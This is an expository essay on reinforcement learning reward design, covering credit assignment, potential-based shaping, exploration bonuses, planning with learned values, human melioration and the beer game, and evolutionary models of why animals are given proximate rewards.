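Credit assignment is working out which earlier acts deserve credit for a later outcome. It was easy in the chain because the reward was always 1 and nothing else was happening.

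Suppose instead that leaving E gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so the average is still 1. With a learning rate of 1, the estimate for E jumps between 0 and 10, and these jumps travel back up the chain. The agent needs a low learning rate to average them out, and even at 0.1 its estimate for E is typically off by about 0.7. But a low learning rate also slows how quickly value moves back along the chain. When the reward is always 1, the estimate for A reaches 90 per cent of its true value after 5 runs at a learning rate of 1, after 14 runs at 0.5, and after 78 runs at 0.1.

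An agent that skips the intermediate states and judges each act by the final result also needs more runs when the delay is longer, because each event between the act and the result adds random variation. Suppose one act's total averages 0.5 higher than another's, and each event adds independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs 32 runs of each act if there is one event in between, and 320 if there are ten.

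Stored values reduce this problem because what is learned from one run can be used in others. The autumn animal can learn the value of being fat from every winter it enters fat, however it got that way, so it then only needs to learn how often eating leads to fat. However, the chain from food to offspring has four links, so even without noise, the value of offspring takes four autumns to reach the act of eating. Many animals do not live that long, which is one reason natural selection might give them a taste for fat instead.

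A computer program can speed this up by recording a run and replaying it from the end backwards, which fills in all five values of the chain after one run. Replay doesn't remove the noise in the rewards, though, and it doesn't help until the agent has reached the reward at least once. Suppose the agent picks at random between two acts in each state, one leading forward and the other back to the start. It needs 62 moves on average to get through five states, and about 2 million to get through twenty.

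The agent also has to distinguish the states whose values it is learning. Suppose a brief light at the start of a trial signals to a rat whether pressing a lever later will bring food. If the rat has forgotten the light by the time the lever appears, good and bad trials look the same to it, and it can learn only one average value for pressing, however much experience it gets.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

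Designers often shorten the wait by adding rewards along the way. They call this reward shaping, and its danger is that the agent may learn to collect the added rewards instead of reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, which says roughly how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

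F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as n grows. In a task that ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's total by −Φ(s₀), so the best policy is still the best, and a nearly best one is still nearly best.

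Ng and his co-authors also proved that an added reward without this form may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move along the row has a reward of −1, the final move to the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To help the bicycle learn faster, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this without limit, so it can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

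With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, the bicycle would still gain 3 points for each step forward but would lose 3 for each step back. The extra rewards cancel on any round trip, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as he has descended.

Klassen quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

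### The best potential and a useful one

Suppose the designer uses the optimal value function itself as the potential. In the five-state chain, going from C to D then brings 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. If the agent could also go from C back to A, that would bring 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.81 = −0.22. Leaving E brings the real reward of 1, less E's potential of 1, which is again 0. In general, the expected reward for an act, including the extra, becomes

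expected value of r + γV(s′), minus V(s)

where V is the optimal value function. By the Bellman equation this is zero for the best act and negative for any other. An agent that cares only about its next reward will therefore act optimally over the whole future, provided it can tell which act has the highest expected reward on the next step.

The proof that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged holds only for agents that take the whole future into account. Suppose the designer wrongly gives A a potential of 1.5. An agent that looks one step ahead will go back from C to A, because this brings 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.81 = 0.54. If it can also stay at A, it will stay forever, because staying brings −0.15 per step and moving on to B brings −0.84. A patient agent leaves, because staying adds up to −1.5, while moving on brings −0.84 once and no further loss. The short-sighted agents that gain most from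 a good potential are therefore also the ones that a bad potential can mislead.

Knowing the optimal value function would require solving the problem, so in practice the designer uses an estimate as the potential. Klassen describes the two examples from Ng and his co-authors. In one, an agent crosses a grid to the opposite corner. It loses a point per step, and its moves go in the intended direction at least 80 per cent of the time. Dividing the distance to the corner by 0.8 gives roughly the number of steps remaining, and the potential is minus that number. In the other, the agent must pick up four numbered flags in order on the way to the goal, and the potential rises by a fifth of the estimated total number of steps each time it collects a flag. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

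Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates include the potentials, provided both have the same experience. For a broad class of ways of choosing acts, their behaviour is also indistinguishable. The potential is therefore a first guess at the value function, which experience can correct. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about how to reach a goal into the initial values. The bonus of 3 points for riding forward, by contrast, is part of the reward itself, so more experience won't stop the learner from pursuing it.

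### Rewarding an agent for what it finds out

A potential that depends only on the current state can't reward an agent for learning. An agent that searches an empty part of a maze and returns to where it started has less of the maze left to search, but its potential is the same because its position is the same.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are still learning about their environment. It treats everything the agent has observed so far as part of the agent's state. The value of that state is what the agent's position would be worth if it had learned nothing, plus the value of what it has learned. A bonus can signal the value of a position, as when a robot footballer is rewarded for getting closer to the ball, or the value of information, as when an agent is rewarded for visiting new places.

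Exploration bonuses go wrong when they reward an agent for gathering useless information. In a well-known example, an agent receives a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. It may get stuck in front of a television that changes channels at random, because it keeps failing to predict the picture, even though nothing on the screen will help it get more reward from its task.

The same formula solves this if the potential depends on the whole history. The extra rewards again cancel, so the best way of learning remains the best. Lidayan and colleagues prove that only bonuses of this form guarantee this result in every problem.

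They tested this by training learners on a simple gambling problem. Each learner gets ten pulls on two slot machines. One machine pays out 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, but the learner doesn't know which is which. At first the learners switched between the machines too much. The researchers then set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. This taught the learners to settle down sooner, and they still reached the best strategy. When the researchers gave the same number directly as a bonus instead, the learners stuck with the first machine that paid, even when it was the bad one, and never reached the best strategy.

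That theorem concerns the best way of learning over an agent's whole life, whereas most engineers care about the behaviour the agent ends up with. To address that final behaviour, Lidayan and colleagues also require that the potential never falls and that it has an upper limit. An agent can then gain from the bonus only by raising the potential further, and eventually there is almost nothing left to gain.

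For example, an agent faces 100 levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers it has tried. With γ at 0.9, once it has tried them all, the formula gives 0.9 × 100 − 100 = −10 on every step. The bonus is then the same whichever lever it pulls, so it no longer affects the agent's choice. In the experiment, agents with this potential tried more levers than agents without a bonus and then settled on the right one. Agents with a standard bonus for varied behaviour kept leaving the right lever to pull others.

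A harder test was a driving problem called Mountain Car, in which a weak car in a valley has to back up one slope to gather enough speed to climb the other. The car loses a point per step until it reaches the goal.

- When the researchers rewarded distance from the bottom of the valley, the car eventually learned to avoid the goal and go on collecting the bonus.
- When they used that distance as an ordinary potential, the best policy didn't change, but learning was no faster. They suspect that this was because the car lost the bonus again every time it rolled back.
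- When they used the greatest distance the car had reached so far in training, smoothed over time, it learned to reach the goal sooner and didn't exploit the bonus.

The ordinary potential neither harmed nor helped in Mountain Car. The theorems guarantee that a bonus won't spoil the final behaviour, but its usefulness depends on how well the designer guessed what is valuable.

### A short search with a learned estimate at the end

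A learned value function is rarely accurate enough for an agent to rely on it one step ahead, so the agent can search a few steps and use the learned estimate only where the search stops. With n steps of search, an error in the estimate is multiplied by γⁿ, as in the earlier bound on truncation.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used this method for simulated robots that must never hit an obstacle. A neural network proposes each move. A safety program, or shield, checks whether the robot could still brake safely afterwards, and overrules the move if not. In earlier systems the shield then simply braked, which kept the robot safe but often left it stuck. The new shield looks for a safe plan with the highest score:

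r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ × Q(sₙ, aₙ)

Here Q is the network's estimate of the long-range value of taking act aₙ in state sₙ. Suppose the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and a puddle lies on the right, beyond the planning horizon. The rewards within the horizon are the same on both sides, so the robot goes left only because of Q.

In the hardest test, two thick rotating walls, each with a small opening, surrounded the goal. Banerjee and colleagues trained robots with planning horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps. The robot with the 1-step horizon earned much less reward and needed the shield much more often. The robot with the 9-step horizon learned faster than the one with the 5-step horizon, but they ended up equally good.

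A horizon of 1 would have been enough if the estimates had been perfect from the start, but they were poor early in training, when some robots got through the first wall and then spent a long time stuck at the second. The network also trained on the planner's moves, so better planning improved the network, which in turn improved the planner's estimates. This may be why extending the search from 5 to 9 steps saved training time but made no difference in the end. The longer search also took more computation, since the amount of search needed grew roughly exponentially with the horizon. These results come from a single environment, and the planner had a perfect model of it, which real robots don't have.

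Game programs combine search and learning in a similar way. DeepMind's AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Its network produces a value for each position and a policy, which is a probability for each possible move. The search uses the policy to decide which moves to examine and the value to judge the positions where it stops.

*Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity* (2022) examined agents of this type in the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues used with people. As the agents learned, their value estimates became more accurate and they planned further ahead. Both changes made them stronger, but policy quality contributed more than planning depth.

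A good policy can greatly reduce the number of sequences an agent has to search. If a player has 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 810,000 sequences of four moves, but a policy that narrows the choice to three moves at each turn leaves only 81. The policy is learned from the results of earlier searches, so the agent doesn't have to repeat them.

Learned knowledge of this kind can also have large gaps. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero played four-in-a-row strongly but failed 93 per cent of a set of puzzles. It had not learned some features of the board that matter to people, and adding a value function modelled on human players improved its accuracy on the puzzles by 15 per cent. It may have failed because the puzzles contained positions it seldom reached in games against itself, so its estimates for them had little chance to improve.

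### When the better option makes everything worse

People also learn values from experience, and psychologists have found that they regularly learn the wrong ones in melioration tasks. In these tasks, one option always gives a larger immediate reward than the other, but choosing it lowers the later rewards from both. Similarly, a firm that cuts spending on training and equipment raises this year's profit but lowers profits in later years.

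Gureckis and Love used a game of this kind called Farming on Mars. Players repeatedly choose between two robots that produce oxygen, and try to collect as much as possible. Nobody tells them that the payoffs depend on their recent choices.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the patient robot gives 10 points plus 5 for each time the player chose it in the last ten turns. The greedy robot always gives 15 points more than the patient one would. A player who always picks the patient robot earns 60 points per turn, compared with 25 for one who always picks the greedy robot. If the first player switches to the greedy robot for one turn, they gain 15 points immediately but lose 5 on each of the next ten turns, for a net loss of 35.

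On every turn, however, the greedy robot gives a larger reward. A player who keeps a running average of each robot's rewards, without regard to past choices, will usually come to prefer the greedy one.

Herrnstein et al. (1993) proposed that melioration has both motivational and cognitive sources. As with the animals that left the autumn food, an observer can't tell the two apart from choices alone. A player who understands the game perfectly but has a discount factor below about 0.76 per turn will pick the greedy robot, because the later losses, once discounted, are smaller than the 15 points. So will a perfectly patient player who doesn't know about the losses.

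If the trouble is cognitive, showing players what state they are in should help. In *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, Gureckis and Love (2009) found that visual cues that clearly matched the underlying state of the task helped people resist the short-term reward. Temporal-difference learning suggests why. If a gauge on the screen shows how many of the last ten choices were patient, a player can learn that a reading of 7 is worth more than a reading of 6. A patient choice then brings visible progress on the next turn, even though its payoff is spread over ten. Without the gauge, the player is like the rat that forgot the light. In a related study, *Learning in noise*, Gureckis and Love (2009) report that learners gave particular weight to information that predicted the current state.

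Other information can lead to worse choices. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don't want to know what you're missing*, told players after each choice what the other option would have earned, which severely reduced their ability to keep choosing what was best in the long run. In the invented game, a player who had just earned 60 points would learn that the greedy robot would have earned 75. The figure is correct, but it draws attention to the immediate difference and away from the effect on later turns.

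### Can melioration be rational?

In *Melioration as Rational Choice*, Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) object to treating melioration as a failure of rationality. Judging people's choices by how much they earn is fair when they know how their acts affect outcomes. In most complex environments, however, they have to learn this from experience, which is difficult. Melioration may then be the best response to what they have had the chance to learn.

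Some earlier results support them. In *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice* (2002), Tunney and Shanks found that people learned to pick the option that was better in the long run when their choices affected the size of the payoffs, but picked the option that was better immediately when their choices affected only the probability of a payoff. Payoffs that either arrive or don't are much noisier, so a rational learner would also have trouble with them.

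Suppose the points in the invented game are percentage chances of winning a fixed prize, and a player notices a difference once it is twice its standard error. The player then needs about 90 turns with each robot to learn the misleading fact that the greedy robot wins 15 percentage points more often. Learning the important fact, that one more patient choice in the last ten raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, takes about 800 turns at each of the two levels of patience.

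But a player who suspects a delayed effect could find it much faster. Choosing only the patient robot for a while and then only the greedy one would reveal the difference between a 60 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of winning. For each robot, the old choices take ten turns to drop out and measuring the result takes about 14 more, so the whole test takes about 50 turns. The defence by Sims and colleagues is therefore strongest for people who have no reason to suspect that their choices affect later payoffs.

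In *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, Neth, Sims and Gray gave players frequent feedback on how much they were on course to earn and how much they could earn. They expected this to overcome the bias towards the immediately better option, but 19 of the 22 participants still favoured that option, with or without the feedback. Players who know they are earning far less than possible have a good reason to try something different for a while. Noisy payoffs alone can't easily explain why they don't, though the feedback didn't tell them what to try.

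### Orders that have not arrived yet

The beer distribution game gives players much more information about how the system works, and they still do badly. John Sterman analysed it in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989). Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place orders with the next player up the chain. An order takes several weeks to arrive. Each case of beer in stock costs the player 50 cents a week, and each case still owed to customers costs a dollar.

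Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight cases a week from then on. Players typically run out of beer, order far too much, and then hold large stocks for weeks. The swings are larger further up the chain, because each player responds to the exaggerated orders of the one below. On average, the teams' costs were about ten times what they would have been under a well-chosen ordering rule.

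Sterman attributed much of this to players ignoring beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a player is 8 cases short and orders take four weeks to arrive. A player who keeps track of what is on order orders 8 extra cases once and waits. A player who looks only at the current shortage orders 8 extra cases every week until the first ones arrive, 32 in all, and ends up with 24 too many.

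As with any long delay, learning from experience is slow in the beer game because the result of an order appears weeks later, after the player has placed several more and the other players have reacted to them. A game of 36 weeks leaves room for only a few such cycles. But the players know that deliveries take time and can write down what they have ordered, so they need much less experience than players on Mars to see what is happening. After the game, many of them blamed the customers, imagining that customer orders had swung as wildly as their own.

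## Why limited agents are given proximate rewards

Players in the beer game were trying to keep total costs down, but that goal gave them little help in deciding how many cases to order this week. They might have done better if somebody had paid them each week for keeping their stock plus their outstanding orders near a sensible level. Such a payment rewards something that nobody values for its own sake, and an agent rewarded this way may be able to earn its reward without achieving the designer's goal. A designer therefore needs a good reason to reward anything except the goal.

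### Animals that could not foresee the links

Natural selection favours genes that leave many copies of themselves, yet animals pursue food, warmth and mates. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why brains don't pursue reproduction directly. He argues that an animal that cared only about reproducing would eat even without hunger, as long as it knew that it had to eat in order to reproduce. It would also stop eating fatty food if it learned that fat no longer helped it reproduce.

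Choosing acts for their effect on reproduction requires knowledge that early brains lacked. Even people have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last century. Early brains could not foresee that a youngster who eats fatty food now is more likely to live through the winter, but they could learn which acts soon bring a reward. On Yudkowsky's account, natural selection therefore produced reward signals that correlate with reproduction over the long run and with behaviour over the short run, so the animal only has to learn how to get more of the apples that taste good.

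Human brains can now foresee many of the links between food and reproduction, so poor foresight doesn't explain why people still enjoy sugar for its own sake. Yudkowsky's explanation is that brains had been learning from rewards for millions of years before any could reason about distant consequences, and the new ability developed as a way of getting the existing rewards. Replacing those rewards with one goal and a store of facts would have required changing many parts at once, which natural selection can't do.

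Engineers can design an agent from scratch, so the historical explanation gives them no reason to use proximate rewards. Poor foresight is a more general explanation, since it applies to any agent that can't trace how its actions lead to distant consequences. But Yudkowsky doesn't work out how strong each reward should be.

### A model of accepting and rejecting

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), an economics paper, works this out for a very simple choice. An animal either accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal with a jealous rival nearby. It succeeds, meaning it survives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Both probabilities vary between occasions. The animal can't observe them, but it receives a signal about each and uses the same fixed rule to turn both signals into estimates.

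Success gives the animal a utility of 1 and failure gives it 0. Accepting also gives it a utility of y, whatever happens afterwards. If y is zero, the animal cares only about success. If y is positive, it enjoys the meal as well. It accepts when

(estimate of p) + y > (estimate of q)

Let δ be the estimate of p minus the estimate of q, and let Δ be the true difference, p − q. The animal accepts when y + δ is above zero, but it should accept when Δ is above zero. Samuelson and Swinkels treat natural selection as a designer that chooses y to make success as likely as possible, given how the animal forms estimates.

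Their Proposition 1 gives the best choice:

average of Δ, over the cases where δ = −y, = 0

The cases where δ = −y are the ones in which the animal is indifferent. A small increase in y changes its behaviour only there, by turning rejections into acceptances. If accepting really is better on average in those cases, the increase helps, and y should go up. If accepting is worse, y should come down. At the best y there is nothing to gain in either direction. (The result assumes that the true difference never falls, on average, as the animal's estimate of it rises.)

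A designer should therefore leave y at zero, and reward only success, if the animal's beliefs are right on average when the options seem equally good to it. Otherwise the designer does better by rewarding or penalising the act itself. An animal that understood its world perfectly would do best with success as its only reward, which agrees with Yudkowsky's claim that a pure reproducer is possible in principle.

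### Why the best reward is one third

One of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples shows how far the best reward can be from the value of the act. An animal's chance of success if it accepts, p, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the animal sees it exactly. Its chance if it rejects, q, is always 1/3, but its signal about q is pure noise, also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal takes both signals at face value.

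With no reward for accepting, the animal is indifferent when p equals the noisy signal. In those cases p averages 1/2, which is 1/6 more than the true q. The animal therefore rejects too often, so some reward for accepting will help.

A reward of y makes the animal indifferent when the noisy signal equals p + y. The signal can't exceed 1, so this happens only when p is between 0 and 1 − y, and p then averages (1 − y)/2. Setting this equal to q gives

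(1 − y)/2 = 1/3, so y = 1/3

The table shows how often the animal succeeds with different rewards, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Reward for accepting | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1/6 | 0.519 |
| 1/3 | 0.525 |
| 2/3 | 0.512 |
| 1 (always accepts) | 0.500 |
| Perfect knowledge of q, no reward | 0.556 |

A reward of 1/6 is too small, although it equals the average advantage of accepting over rejecting (1/2 − 1/3). A designer would choose 1/6 by setting the reward equal to the value of the act, or by correcting the animal's average mistake, since the animal believes on average that the options are equal. With that reward, p still averages about 0.42 in the cases where the animal is indifferent. This is well above 1/3, so a slightly larger reward would improve the animal's choices on average. The right reward depends only on the close choices, because a small change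 in the reward has no effect on the others, which are the majority.

Even the best reward recovers less than half of what the animal loses through ignorance. It shifts every choice by the same amount, so it can't remove the noise in the animal's judgment.

The animal in the autumn example knew nothing about winter, so it needed a taste for eating as strong as the whole value of eating. An act needs no reward for consequences that the animal already understands and enjoys. In Samuelson and Swinkels' example, an animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship itself.

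Samuelson and Swinkels's other examples separate the reward from average beliefs even more sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when an animal estimates the advantage of accepting an option at t, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5t. If its estimates average 0.4, the true advantage averages 0.3, so the animal overrates the option. The best reward for accepting is still positive, at 0.2, because accepting and refusing are equally good on average when the animal thinks accepting is worse by 0.2. If its estimates carried less information, so that the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1t, the best reward would be 1, enough to override any estimate. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to the urge to blink, which nobody can resist for long, and people hardly ever have reliable information that they should resist it.

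An animal can also need a penalty for accepting even when its estimates of both options are correct on average. In another example, accepting and rejecting each succeed a quarter of the time on average, but the animal's estimate for rejecting never exceeds a half. Its best opportunities, where p is above a half, are therefore never close decisions. In close decisions, accepting succeeds only about 18 per cent of the time, so the animal should be discouraged from accepting.

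### Adjusting a taste and installing a belief

In the example with the reward of 1/3, natural selection would gain nothing by only giving the animal a better rule for forming estimates. As long as the rule turns a higher signal into a higher estimate and treats both signals alike, an animal with no reward for accepting will accept whenever the signal for p is the higher one, and it will succeed half the time. To do better, it would need a separate rule for each kind of signal, and so would have to know that one is accurate and the other worthless.

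Samuelson and Swinkels think that natural selection can rarely give animals knowledge of how their actions affect reproduction. If animals differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection can favor the degree of liking that leads to the most descendants, however complicated the route from carrots to offspring. But building in an understanding of how vitamin A affects the body, and how those effects influence reproduction, would require many coordinated changes to the brain. Animals can't learn these facts from experience fast enough either.

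This argument is reasonable, but their model assumes it. Real animals don't apply one rule to every kind of information. Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, also object that the model's animals respond only to what they currently perceive and don't use memory. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that an animal's judgment is coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets, and that claim is enough to make some rewards for acts worthwhile.

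If an animal makes different mistakes in different situations, the best reward for the same act will differ too. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak already on hand with one that must be hunted. In their example, both are worth the same on average, but the value of hunting varies much more, so an animal that thinks the hunt is a bad idea is more likely to be right than one that thinks the same about eating the steak on hand. The best reward is 1/8 for the hunted steak and 3/8 for the one on hand. If the pleasure of eating has to be the same in both cases, a penalty of 1/4 for leaving a visible steak uneaten makes up the difference.

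Samuelson and Swinkels use their model to explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the table but easy to ignore in the pantry, and why someone certain of keeping to a diet may still avoid places with rich food. A standard model of impatience doesn't explain the second case, since the dieter isn't going to give in. Their model makes sense of this behaviour, but they offer no measurements to show that people's temptations are strongest where their information was poorest.

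### When experience comes too late or kills

Samuelson and Swinkels describe a complementary argument by Robson (2001), in whose model animals must learn from experience which foods are most useful where they live. An animal rewarded only for descendants has very few results to learn from. Suppose a better diet adds 0.2 surviving young per year, and the yearly number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The animal would need about 200 years on each diet before the difference was twice its standard error. If instead it enjoys certain nutrients, and the better food gives one more unit of pleasure per meal with the same standard deviation, eight meals of each are enough.

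An inherited liking for a nutrient also works in places where the animal's ancestors never lived. The animal tries the foods it finds there and learns which ones contain the nutrient, so it doesn't need to inherit a list of local foods. Proximate rewards can therefore make an animal more flexible than fixed habits would.

Some lessons are too dangerous to learn from experience. Samuelson and Swinkels ask why many people fear snakes, even when told that a particular snake is harmless, while few fear mushrooms. In their hypothetical example, each trip through a snake-infested swamp has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise harmless. Eating a poisonous mushroom is fatal 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise makes the eater sick.

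Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but somebody who eats it will almost certainly fall ill, survive and never touch it again. The swamp gives no warning, and a person has a 63 per cent chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. An inborn fear is most useful where people could go on underestimating a danger until it kills them.

### What nature knows and what the individual knows

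The animals in Samuelson and Swinkels' model process information badly, but Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, show that an animal can draw perfect conclusions from everything it observes and still need proximate rewards. In their model, useful information is split between "Nature" and the individual, and neither part is enough on its own. Nature's part, such as the fact that fatty food is good for primates, comes from a long evolutionary past and is represented in inherited tastes. The individual knows where today's food is and how strong the prey looks.

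Natural selection could in principle have combined inherited and local information by giving every individual the inherited information as knowledge, but Rayo and Robson think this is unrealistic. People aren't born knowing that they will have healthier children with a partner whose immune system is compatible with their own, but some research suggests that such partners smell good to them. Inheriting an instruction for every situation would require an immense list. The remaining solution is to shape the individual's rewards and let the individual choose using local information.

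They prove that, under certain assumptions, this can lead to the best possible choice given both kinds of information. One assumption is that better conditions always make it worth doing more of each act. The reward that achieves this is the number of offspring plus a term that depends only on the act and on Nature's information.

Their simplest example concerns how much of something to do. The best amount is unknown, and an animal loses offspring in proportion to the square of its distance from that amount. Inherited information suggests the amount s and local information suggests t. The best choice is an average of the two, with a weight λ on s that represents Nature's share of the total precision:

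x = λs + (1 − λ)t

The animal knows t but not s. It will choose this amount anyway if it maximises

offspring − λ/(1 − λ) × (x − s)²

For instance, x might be the number of kilograms of fat to store before winter. If s is 10, t is 4 and Nature's information is three times as precise as the animal's, λ is 0.75 and the penalty is 3 × (x − 10)². An animal that cared only about offspring would store 4 kilograms, the best amount based on its own information alone. With the penalty, it stores 8.5, the best amount based on both its own information and Nature's. It experiences the penalty as discomfort when it is too thin or too fat, and it doesn't need to know why.

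This reward does better than the flat bonus for accepting in Samuelson and Swinkels' model because it varies with the amount and because the animal makes no mistakes in handling its own evidence. Both models imply that a proximate reward should be strong where the individual's own information is poor compared with the information built into the reward. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers rarely have a good reason to approach a polar bear, but they have many good reasons to cross a river, and the hiker on the bank is the best judge of those reasons. This is an anecdote rather than a test, and hikers may also fear bears more simply because bears are more dangerous per encounter.

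### Do rewards still follow value?

If a reward only fills the gap left by an animal's ignorance, its strength need not match the value of the act. Korb and Brumley accept this explanation, which they call Gap Theory, but object to a further conclusion they attribute to the economists, that rewards are unrelated to reproductive value and so sex is fun only by accident. This would follow only if animals' errors were unrelated to an act's value. If animals tend to underestimate the benefit of very good acts and the harm of very bad ones, filling the gaps will make good acts pleasant and bad acts unpleasant, as most people would expect.

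They also argue that feelings are simpler than predictions and probably evolved first. Animals at that stage had only their feelings to guide them, so pleasure had to follow value closely. Predictions evolved later, in animals that already had these feelings.

To test this, Korb and Brumley simulated populations of agents on a grid. Each agent inherited a reward for one of two acts and passed it on to its offspring with small changes. The correlation between reward and reproductive success was 0.012 when agents underestimated the value of the act, −0.0125 when they overestimated it, and practically zero when they were accurate. The first two correlations are statistically distinguishable from zero, but far too small to support the common belief that pleasure follows value. In a further experiment, rewards for the act ended up higher when they began to evolve before predictions did, as the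 historical argument implies.

These simulations test the economists' model only weakly, because the true probabilities of success were the same for every agent throughout each run. Samuelson and Swinkels set this case aside as trivial, since selection can then simply reward whichever act is better. Their analysis of close decisions matters when the better act varies from one occasion to the next.

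The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Samuelson and Swinkels never say that rewards and value are unrelated. In their example where the true advantage is 0.1 + 0.5t, raising the 0.1 increases both the act's value and the best reward. They conclude that very valuable acts will tend to have strong rewards. Korb and Brumley quote a later abstract by Rayo and Robson that is closer to the claim they attack, since it describes the strength of a preference as determined by the individual's ignorance of an outcome's significance. Korb and Brumley are right that ignorance and value may be correlated, but neither side has measured how closely in real animals.

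### Searching for the best reward

Engineers can treat choosing a reward as an optimisation problem and solve it by experiment. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward for an agent as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might meet. Fitness here measures whatever the designer wants. The agent never sees its fitness and learns only from the reward.

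In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by 1 for each step on which the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each for a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The best one penalised a hungry agent by 0.05 if it was also thirsty and by 0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward function that beat the best purely food-based one included some penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties helped. When being free of thirst was too rewarding, the agent kept drinking and seldom ate.

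The locations of food and water changed from one lifetime to the next, but the need for water stayed the same. The best reward reflected that need, and each agent learned the locations for itself. Rayo and Robson's model divides information in the same way, although here the agent was a simple learner and the reward came from a computer search.

In another experiment, food appeared only inside closed boxes, and in one version only in the second half of the agent's life. The best reward made opening boxes attractive from the start. Agents with this reward spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which did nothing for their fitness and would have looked like play to an observer. They were ready to eat as soon as food arrived, whereas agents with a food-based reward had to begin learning then.

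### A substitute for looking further ahead

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, ask when an engineer should expect such a reward to help. They separate the designer's reward, which measures how well the agent has done, from the internal reward, which the agent pursues. The designer looks for

R* = the R that maximises E[designer's return | an agent with internal reward R acts in the environment]

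Sorg calls this the optimal reward problem in a later thesis. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the best internal reward can't do worse than it, and is likely to do better when a limitation keeps the agent from making good use of the designer's reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with no limitations would gain nothing from a different reward.

The first experiment limited how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird moved through three dead-end corridors to reach a worm at the end of one of them. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see where the worm was, but it might have to look 8 steps ahead to find a plan that ended in eating. If it could look only 3 steps ahead and the worm was further away, every plan had a value of zero, so the bird moved at random.

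The internal reward combined eating with a bonus for doing things that the bird hadn't done recently. For an act last taken c steps ago in the same place, the bonus was proportional to

1 − 1/c

so an act from 2 steps ago counted 0.5 and one from 100 steps ago counted 0.99. This made the bird search the corridors systematically until a worm came within its planning range. The researchers tuned the weights on eating and on the bonus separately for each planning depth, by simulating birds in this world and counting worms.

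The tuned reward helped a great deal when the bird could plan ahead, but by fewer than 8 steps. In some cases it helped as much as at least two extra steps of planning. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all, which ignored every reward, or to one that could plan 8 or more steps, which already behaved optimally. With five possible acts per step, planning two more steps multiplies the number of act sequences by 25, so the tuned reward can save a lot of computation.

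In a second experiment, the bird could now plan almost without limit, but it couldn't see the worm until it was standing on it, and it didn't remember which corridors it had checked.

| Agent | Worms per step | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Tuned internal reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Unbounded agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 9 |

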